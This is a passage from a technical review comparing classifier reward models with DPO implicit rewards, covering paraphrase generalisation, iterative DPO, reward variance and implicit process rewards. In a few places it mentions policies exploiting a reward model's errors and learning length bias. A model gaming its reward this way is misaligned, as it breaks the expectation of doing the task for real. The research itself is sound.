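The experiment used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each randomly paired with one of the four original chosen answers and one of the four rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model were trained from four base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.2), with three seeds each. Training ran for 50 epochs and updated every parameter, including those in the network that computes the hidden representations.

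| Answers | Prompts | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

The results were similar with higher and lower learning rates and with values of β from 0.005 to 0.1, so an unlucky choice of settings doesn't explain them. The implicit reward also did no worse on new prompts than on old ones, which fits the idea that new wording is the problem.

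Under Theorem 2, a classifier's success should depend on the max-margin separator. In a test of this prediction, a separator computed from the base models' representations before any reward training ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. The base models therefore already contained the information that the classifier needed.

### Why the accuracy is below chance

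A reward model that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would be about 50% accurate, as in Theorem 2. The implicit reward was 2% accurate, so it almost always gave disagreement the higher reward. The experiment doesn't show which of several possible reasons explains this.

Razin and colleagues attribute this dependence to the negative coefficients. Training raises the probability of "yes" and "sure" after phrases like "A truthful reply is", which takes probability from "certainly" and "absolutely" in similar contexts. It also lowers the probability of "no" and "never", which leaves more for "nope". Both effects shift the implicit reward toward the rejected answer when the pair is paraphrased. This can happen in longer answers, where each token follows different text. The theorem's assumptions rule it out, because the effect on synonyms cancels when the chosen and rejected tokens follow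 the same context.

The opening words may matter just as much. In training, "My" opens only rejected answers ("My judgement: no"), which appear in about half the prompts. At test time, both of the paraphrased chosen answers open with "My", while the paraphrased rejected answers open with "I", which never opens a training answer. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of "My" as an opening word by 5 and leaves "I" unchanged. Every paraphrased chosen answer then starts 5 behind the rejected one, and is ranked correctly only if its remaining tokens make up the difference. This could produce an accuracy near zero even if the words "certainly" and "nope" had no effect.

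That explanation still involves an overreliance on particular tokens, which the classifier trained on the same answers avoided. But it would make the result less general, because most paraphrases of good answers don't begin with a word that training has marked as bad. The small number of paraphrases is also a concern. Two chosen and two rejected texts make only four possible pairs, so an accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward got the same few comparisons wrong on prompt after prompt. Swapping the openings would show whether "My" is the main cause. If it is, the implicit reward should do well on pairs like "I lean toward certainly" and "My response would be nope".

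Training can also move the hidden representations, which the theorem holds fixed. If a step could move the representation after the prompt directly, it would add a multiple of the difference between the chosen token's output row and the rejected token's. The raw score of any other token $t$ would then change in proportion to

$$U_t \cdot \big(U_{y^+} - U_{y^-}\big)$$

where $U_t$ is the output row for $t$. This has the same form as the classifier's formula, with output rows in place of hidden representations. It can help the implicit reward, because a step that prefers "yes" to "no" also raises "certainly" if its row resembles the row for "yes".

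It can also go wrong, especially when the chosen and rejected words mean nearly the same thing. Their rows then mostly cancel, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), from which Razin and colleagues adapted their formula for the implicit reward, reports using DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". In all eight runs that the analysis kept, "Yes" was among the three words whose probability rose most, with an average rise of 0.40. A reward based on those probabilities would have moved towards "Yes", the opposite of both training answers.

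Complete reversal seems unusual outside small experiments like these. In the larger chat and mathematics experiments, the implicit reward's average accuracy on reworded answers stayed above 50%. Real answers are long and varied, so most of the token effects probably cancel out.

### Two other differences that don't explain the gap

Two other differences from the classifier could explain the gap. The implicit reward uses hidden representations from partway through the answer, which might be misleading because half an answer can mean something different from the whole. It also depends on a reference model.

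Razin and colleagues tested each difference by removing it. They trained a classifier whose head takes the average of the representations at all positions in the answer, and an implicit reward that uses only the policy's log-probability, without a reference model. They trained both on the same UltraFeedback pairs as the standard versions, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and using three seeds. Each variant behaved like its standard version. Both implicit rewards were less accurate than both classifiers on reworded answers, but at least as accurate on mathematics and code.

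These checks used one base model and one training set. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate representations could matter in tasks where the last token can reverse an answer's meaning. A difference that doesn't cause the gap may still change its size, as the reference model did in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments.

The generative reward model is a better test of the wording explanation because it also uses the output layer but copes better with rewording. Razin and colleagues derived how a training step changes its score, which is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked if an answer is correct. The coefficients in this derivation depend on the probabilities of tokens such as "Yes" and "No" after the question, and the answer's wording enters through the hidden representation. The coefficient for a good training answer can't be negative, so its term always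 raises the reward of unseen answers that resemble it. The coefficient for a bad training answer can have either sign, so the match with the classifier isn't exact. In the Persona experiment, the generative model ranked all the paraphrases correctly.

### Where the theory stops

Theorem 2 describes words that never appear in training, but a large preference dataset contains nearly every common word many times. Once a word such as "certainly" appears in a chosen or rejected answer, its output row changes and the proof no longer applies. The theorem should therefore describe small or narrow datasets best. This could partly explain why the implicit reward was far behind the classifier on held-out chat pairs after training on 2,000 pairs, but level with it in Lin and colleagues' larger experiment. Nobody has tested this by varying the vocabulary of the training answers while keeping the number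 of pairs fixed.

Freezing the representations is a stronger simplification. Razin and colleagues note that training the whole network adds terms to both formulas, and that these terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They argue that the extra terms don't cancel the effect, because they still found it when they trained every parameter. This is reasonable evidence for the models they tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters, but it isn't a proof.

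The theory also doesn't explain why the implicit reward sometimes wins under domain shift. It does give a reason for the classifier to lose its advantage there. The classifier learns a direction that separates better chat answers from worse ones, and nothing guarantees that the same direction separates working programs from faulty ones. For two test answers $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ to the same prompt, one training step changes the gap between their scores by

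$$\eta\, w\, \big(h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_1} - h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_2}\big) \cdot \big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

If the two answers are a program and a copy with one token changed, the first difference may be small and have little to do with what made one chat answer better than another. The classifier could then do no better than chance. But this doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better than chance on code.

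### The classifier depends on its base model

A classifier generalises through the representations it inherits, which can carry unwanted preferences as well as useful ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score a list of one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

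The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success". Communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family". When asked about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the Gemma models' ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

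The ten models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own classifiers from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. The difference between the two classifiers was largest early in training, shrank over roughly the first third, and then levelled off. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, where removing most of the difference took about 100,000 pairs. A classifier built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma classifier did, and it still differed from the Llama classifier at every amount of data they tried.

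The preferences predate the reward training, since the base models' probabilities for the same words show the same split, both before and after instruction tuning. We would expect this from the classifier's formula. A preference dataset probably contains few pairs that compare "freedom" with "love", so the scores of those words depend mostly on how their representations align with those of other answers, and each base model arranges its representations differently.

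The size of the effect is easy to overinterpret. The questions have no correct answer, so the results don't show that either base model makes a classifier less accurate. One-word answers are also very different from what reward models usually score, although earlier work by Brian Christian and others found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The team trained their classifiers with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network. Training the whole network might override more of what the base model had learned.

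Christian and colleagues did not train any implicit rewards with DPO, so their study can't show whether a classifier inherits more from its base model than a DPO reward does. They use the term "implicit reward" for the log-ratio between two existing models, such as Llama and Gemma, which measures how the two differ and involves no preference data. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response, so "freedom" doesn't start with a higher reward for being more probable under Llama. But each training step changes the implicit reward through dot products of the base model's representations, so it could well inherit some of the same preferences.

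## What happens to a language model trained on each reward?

In the available comparisons, policies trained on a classifier's labels improved more than policies trained on implicit-reward labels, though both usually improved. But a reward model's ranking accuracy only loosely predicts how good the resulting policy is. In several experiments, the more accurate of two reward models produced the weaker policy.

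### How iterative DPO uses a reward

Iterative DPO is a convenient setting for comparing the two rewards, because the reward has only one job, which is to choose the training pairs. Lin and colleagues ran it in five steps:

1. Train the starting model with DPO on a preference dataset to get the first policy.
2. Choose a reward and keep it fixed. It is either a classifier trained on the same dataset or the implicit reward of the policy from step 1.
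3. Have the current policy write eight answers to each prompt in a new collection.
4. Score the eight answers, and keep the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer.
5. Train the policy with DPO on these pairs, then return to step 3.

Step 4 involves both prompt shift and response shift, because the prompts come from a new collection and the current policy generates the responses. After the first round, the policy has also been trained using the reward's earlier scores, so it generates more of the kinds of responses that the reward scores too highly.

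Keeping only the best and worst of eight answers can reduce labelling errors in one way and increase them in another. These two usually differ more than two random answers, so they are easier to rank. But one badly overrated answer can be chosen as the best of the eight. If a reward badly overrates one answer in twenty, about 10% of random pairs contain such an answer, compared with about 34% of groups of eight.

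### The Gemma-2B test

Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2B, and ran two rounds with each. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a language model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%), which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Source of labels | Starting model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
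|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Training on the classifier's labels raised the win rate 3.8 points above the DPO policy's, while training on the implicit reward's labels raised it 1.0 point. With 805 instructions, the sampling error on each win rate is roughly one point, so the classifier's advantage is probably real, but the improvement from implicit labels could be noise. The test used one small model, and the paper doesn't report how much its results vary between seeds.

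### A comparison with a known true reward

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the labelling step directly. They relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model built on Mistral-7B and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained a classifier and a DPO policy from the same Pythia checkpoint, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They then used each reward to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated answers, and the classifier was more accurate at every group size.

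They also trained new policies on each reward's preference probabilities for the original pairs. The policy trained on the classifier's probabilities had a higher win rate and true reward. Because this test generated no new answers, the difference must come from the labels. However, the true reward was a trained reward model, which may be easier for a classifier to imitate than human judgement.

A classifier can also make iterative DPO fail. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels, then compared ordinary DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO that used a classifier. The table shows the average of each policy's two win rates, in percent, against the starting model's answers and against the dataset's chosen answers.

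| Probability of flipping a label | Ordinary DPO | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.30 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 0.45 | 37.6 | 11.3 |

At the highest noise level, the iterative policy beat its starting model only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO. This is probably because the classifier, trained on nearly random labels, had learned the wrong preferences, and each round pushed the policy further towards them. The experiment didn't test iterative training with labels from the implicit reward, so it doesn't show which reward tolerates more noise.

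### Policies that label their own answers

Several teams skip the classifier and use the implicit reward alone. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They generated 16 answers per prompt with each model, used its implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained it on those pairs with DPO. After each round they recalculated the reward from the newest version of the model and the version before it, whereas Lin and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

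After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B beta and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. These are large gains for a method that collects no new human judgements. But Chen and colleagues had modified the procedure by subtracting a length penalty from the reward and replaying original UltraFeedback pairs as part of the training data. The table shows what each change contributed in Zephyr's first round.

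| Length penalty | Replayed pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| No | Yes | 15.9 | 2,600 |
| Yes | No | 18.9 | 2,109 |
| Yes | Yes | 19.0 | 1,848 |

Without either change, the implicit reward improved the policy by only 0.6 points, close to the 0.9-point gain in Lin and colleagues' first round. Another round of ordinary DPO on the old pairs did just as well, at 13.4%. The answers that the unmodified reward preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected, so DPO mostly taught the policy to write longer answers. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Lin and colleagues tested the unmodified reward, while most of Chen and colleagues' gain came from correcting its length bias.

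One of Chen and colleagues' results favours the implicit reward over a classifier. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. A classifier trained on the same data from the same base model agreed on 62.4%, and a public classifier trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%.

The choice of test pairs probably helped the implicit reward, though. The pairs came from a dataset built using its length-adjusted scores, so each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers. A reward is usually most reliable on pairs whose scores differ widely. A fairer test would use each reward's scores to select its pairs from the same sixteen answers.

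*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for the implicit reward on the grounds that classifiers suffer from distribution shift during training, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy because it is computed from the policy. This does keep the implicit reward up to date, but it adds no information about what people prefer. If the policy has come to overuse numbered steps, its implicit reward probably overrates them too. In Lin and colleagues' first round, the implicit reward was computed from the same policy that wrote the answers, and its labels were still less useful than the classifier's.

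Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared four sources of labels over three rounds with Mistral-7B. One source was the policy itself, prompted to judge its own answers. Another combined this judge with the implicit reward, by training the two to agree and using only the pairs on which they did. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

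| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| External classifier | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Implicit reward and judge combined | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

The classifier again produced a better policy than the implicit reward alone, but it was a Skywork model trained on other preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type. The implicit reward was also at a disadvantage in the first round, because the initial model had been fine-tuned on good answers but not yet trained with DPO. Its implicit reward therefore contained no learned preferences, which may be why that round didn't help.

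The combined method did much better than the external classifier. In ordinary self-labelling, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge and the implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On RewardBench, labels were more accurate where the two agreed. An implicit reward that is mediocre alone can therefore be useful for checking the judge's labels.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) extends self-labelling by applying a DPO model's implicit reward to other languages. It is unclear how long a policy can keep improving this way. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds and warn that training can collapse if the initial implicit reward is poor.

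### Why reward margins matter in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable to the extent that its reward exceeds the average for that prompt, so the size of the differences between rewards matters as well as their order. If all the answers a policy is likely to write have nearly the same reward, the policy barely changes, even if those rewards rank the answers perfectly.

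Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect through the reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards of a policy's answers to one prompt are spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big(\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big)$$

The variance is half the average squared margin between two answers drawn from the policy. Suppose the policy writes the blotting and scrubbing answers equally often. Scores of 2.0 and 0.9 give a variance of 0.30, while scores of 1.46 and 1.44 give 0.0001, even though the ranking accuracy is the same.

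Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so a fair comparison first puts the rewards on a common scale.

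The team tested this with Pythia-2.8B, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. Policies trained on this reward improved more slowly than policies trained on ordinary classifiers that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the training reward's variance and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the team deliberately included the compressed reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

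Razin and colleagues also measured reward margins when they compared classifiers and implicit rewards. They divided each margin by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on the test set to remove differences in scale.

| Trained on | Test pairs | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.98 | 0.76 |
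| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The classifier had the larger margin in every row, which should help reinforcement learning, but the theorem implies only a modest effect. In the first row, the implicit reward's margin is 20% smaller. If the two margin distributions differ only in scale, the implicit reward's variance is about 36% lower and its minimum training time about 16% longer. The real slowdown could be larger, since the theorem gives only a lower limit on training time. The margins were measured on dataset pairs, not on a policy's own answers, and the main experiments didn't include reinforcement learning on either reward.

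A large margin helps only if the reward ranks answers correctly. When both rewards were trained on chat data and tested on other domains, the classifier had the larger margin but was about 10 points less accurate than the implicit DPO reward. A policy trained on the classifier's scores for mathematics and code might change faster, but more often in the wrong direction.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

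Ivison and colleagues trained four classifiers, with 13B or 70B parameters, on either UltraFeedback or a larger mixture of datasets. They used each classifier to train the same 13B policy with PPO, and separately to pick the best of several answers from the policy before PPO (best-of-N). The last two columns give average scores on sets of benchmarks that test the answers themselves.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-N | PPO policy |
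|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B mixture model was almost 19 points more accurate on RewardBench than the 13B UltraFeedback model, but its PPO policy scored 0.6 points lower. One possible reason is that all four policies were trained on UltraFeedback prompts, where the mixture model's training on other tasks may have been of little use. The four PPO averages differ by only 1.2 points, so higher accuracy more likely made little difference than did harm. A larger reward model did help with grade-school math problems. When both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, moving from 13B to 70B raised the policy's accuracy from 53% to 58%.

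Ivison and colleagues also trained PPO and DPO policies on the four datasets where the implicit reward beat a matched classifier on RM-Bench. Each PPO policy learned from a classifier. The table compares the implicit reward's lead in ranking accuracy with the PPO policy's lead over the DPO policy.

| Trained on | Implicit reward's lead on RM-Bench | PPO policy's lead over DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
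| HH-RLHF | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| StackExchange | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Nectar | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 5.3 | 1.2 |

On all four datasets, the classifier was less accurate but the policy trained with it was slightly better, so we can't predict which policy will be better from which reward leads on a benchmark. The classifier may not have been the better reward to train on, though, because PPO has the separate advantage of learning from the policy's own answers.

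Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal with language models that judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only the verdict. But when each judge labelled fresh pairs for DPO throughout training, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator. Similarly, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run, which had 82.3% accuracy.

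The evaluator was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges that did best. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in 42, which is inconclusive. Judge accuracy still mattered, since policies reached much higher peak ratings with trained judges than with untrained ones, which were far less accurate.

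### What ranking accuracy can predict

How well a reward's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy depends on how developers use the reward. In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward always picks the best available answer, so accuracy on the candidate answers is the right measure. In iterative DPO, the reward has to identify the best and worst answers in a group, which is close to what ranking accuracy measures. In reinforcement learning, the margins between scores also matter. A less accurate reward can produce faster progress at first, but Razin and colleagues found that the true reward then levels off sooner and may fall as the policy exploits the reward's errors.

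The source of the test answers matters in all three uses. In the Pythia experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five classifiers on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and the policy's own answers. The classifier trained only on UltraFeedback answers ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A test on UltraFeedback pairs would therefore give a higher score to the classifier that was worse at ranking the policy's answers.

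The three-point gap in Lin and colleagues' main experiment is thus a reason to expect more labelling errors from an implicit reward when prompts and answers are unfamiliar. We can't tell from this gap whether the trained policy will be worse, or by how much. A reward's accuracy and variance may also differ from one policy's answers to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, which reward model gave the best result depended on the starting policy.

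## When is the implicit reward used anyway, and can either model be improved?

Anyone who has a DPO model and its reference model already has an implicit reward, with no further training. That reward also scores each token, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do. In mathematics, where a computer can check final answers, researchers use these token scores to judge the individual steps of a solution. Changes to training have improved both kinds of reward model on unfamiliar data. Generative reward models are a third option, though they often need more compute.

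### Step scores without step labels

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward to a whole answer. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, training also discourages the six good steps before it. A process reward model scores each step separately, but it normally needs a label for each step, and human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method from 2023, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step, then labels the step by how many of those solutions are correct. Eight continuations from each of ten steps require 80 extra solutions.

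In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an implicit reward to score the steps of a solution without using step labels. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was right. They trained one version with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and another with a cross-entropy loss, which treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that a solution is right and needs no pairs. To score a step, they added up the implicit reward's terms for its tokens.

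The running total of these terms acts as a forecast of the final reward. After $t$ tokens, it is

$$q_t = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid y_{<k})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left(e^{r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. A step's score is the change in this total. The average favours good endings, especially when $\beta$ is small. In the earlier example, "Blot" was equally likely to lead to a reward of 2 or 0. The plain average is 1, but the forecast is 1.43 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.97 with the value of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used. A low $\beta$ can therefore make the forecast too optimistic about a step that only sometimes leads to a right answer.

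The equation holds for any pair of language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own score for the whole solution, but not that this score is right.

In the main test, three language models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, and the reward was used to pick the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, and the cross-entropy version 48.4%. A process reward model trained by Math-Shepherd's method on the same problems reached 47.8%, while a single attempt with no selection was right 39.1% of the time. Math-Shepherd's method took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training combined.

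The comparison didn't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same solutions, so it doesn't show that the implicit reward picks whole answers better than a classifier would. It does give a realistic example of a model that checks solutions better than it writes them. DPO training produced the best reward but cut the model's own accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2% to 25.8%.

Other methods can also produce step scores from final answers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, guessed each step's label from whether the solution ended correctly, then adjusted the training to allow for wrong guesses. Their model scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 31.3 for EurusPRM, a public model that uses the log-ratio. Different training data may explain part of the difference. (*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" for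 both approaches, because neither needs step labels.)

### What the second model costs

The implicit reward needs token probabilities from both the policy and the reference model, which takes extra GPU time. Yuan and colleagues found that using it instead of an ordinary process reward model added 50% to the total GPU time for writing and scoring solutions when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, but only 10% when a 70-billion-parameter model did, because writing then took most of the time.

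Scoring without the reference model avoids the extra computation. This made DPO models much less accurate on RewardBench but barely changed accuracy in their experiment, perhaps partly because raw probability is already informative on these problems. Choosing solutions by the starting Llama model's own probabilities, without any reward training, gave a correct solution 45.8% of the time.

### Training on totals, using the parts

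Because the training labels come from checking final answers, developers can keep retraining the implicit reward on the policy's newest solutions during reinforcement learning. PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui, Lifan Yuan and others published in 2025, does this. Frequent retraining reduces the distribution shift that makes implicit rewards unreliable, but it requires an easy way to check answers, which tasks such as writing a condolence letter lack.

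Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training in this approach constrains only the total score of a finished solution, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of its parts. If a correct four-step solution should total 2, step scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 fit the label exactly as well as 3, 0, 0 and −1, but the second set wrongly penalises the last step. The model may also reward formatting that happens to be common in correct solutions.

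Their repair trains the score at every token. They divide the running total by the number of tokens so far:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{q_t}{t}$$

The loss pushes this value above a positive margin throughout a correct solution and below the corresponding negative margin throughout an incorrect one. This also lowers the value of good early steps in a solution that later fails. But similar openings appear in successful solutions, so the value should come to reflect how often solutions that start that way succeed.

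The table compares Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy method with the repaired version. ProcessBench scores are F1, which combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't. The selection columns show how often each reward picked a correct solution, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | ProcessBench, original | ProcessBench, repaired | Selection, original | Selection, repaired |
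|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The repair helps most on ProcessBench, where the solutions have a different format from the training data. In the selection test, the solutions came from the same policy as the training data, and the gains were small for every base model except the smallest. The repaired reward still uses the log-ratio, so the log-ratio can't be the only cause of the original's poor results under format shift. However, the repair changes the length normalisation, adds the margin and trains on partial solutions all at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

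Even after the repair, single-token scores still predicted poorly whether a solution was correct. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens, had the policy complete one solution from each, and found a correlation of only 0.02 between score and correctness. One completion is a noisy test of a token, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a token's score as its contribution to the answer.

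The repair helped reinforcement learning. Across five mathematics benchmarks, policies trained with Qwen3-8B averaged 33.5% when they learned only from final answers, 34.4% with PRIME and 36.3% with the repaired reward. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 9.8%, 9.2% and 9.9%. When the team retrained the reward during reinforcement learning in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the reward's accuracy quickly fell towards chance until they corrected for imbalances between right and wrong solutions.

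### Scoring turns instead of tokens

In conversations, developers can add up the token scores within each of the model's replies, or turns. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) because the token scores were unstable. In a tutoring conversation, the scores of words such as "with" and "please" fluctuated from one training step to the next, while the ranking of whole turns settled quickly. Adding up the token scores cancels errors in how the model divides the reward within a turn, but not errors in how it divides the reward between turns.

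They also tested a normalised version, which shares out the conversation's actual outcome reward. If turn $k$ has a total of $R_k$, its share is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on the highest-scoring turn. Suppose three turns have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the outcome reward is 0.8 and $\eta = 1$. The turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The totals now affect only how the reward is divided, so drift in their overall level can't change its size.

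The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks with a simulated user. The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each conversation with others from the same prompt. Its columns show answer accuracy for tutoring, overlap with a target document for writing, and a diagnosis score for medical advice.

| Reward | Tutoring | Writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
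| Final outcome only | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| PRIME, by token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Turn totals | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Normalised turn totals | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The normalised version also beat PRIME on every task with two other algorithms. To test the turn scores, the study compared them with the best and worst turns that three human experts had agreed on in 32 conversations. The normalised scores matched 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, but calling a strong language model throughout training would be slow and expensive.

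### Normalising the implicit reward

These repairs address how the implicit reward divides credit. N-DPO, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), is meant instead to stop DPO from distorting the probabilities of answers that training never covers. DPO can lower the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer, and the lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

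N-DPO adds a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability close to its starting value:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar\pi(y) = \pi(y)^{1/n}$ is the probability of an $n$-token answer, adjusted for length. If the adjusted probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers start at 0.4 and 0.3 and move to 0.45 and 0.25, the sum stays at 0.7 and there is no penalty. If they fall to 0.35 and 0.15, the model's preference still shifts toward the chosen answer, but the penalty is $0.11\lambda$.

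The team trained each model on UltraFeedback, then measured the implicit reward's ranking accuracy on that dataset and on two from other sources. One of these, HelpSteer2, contains human judgements collected by Nvidia.

| Base model | Training | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | N-DPO | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 |
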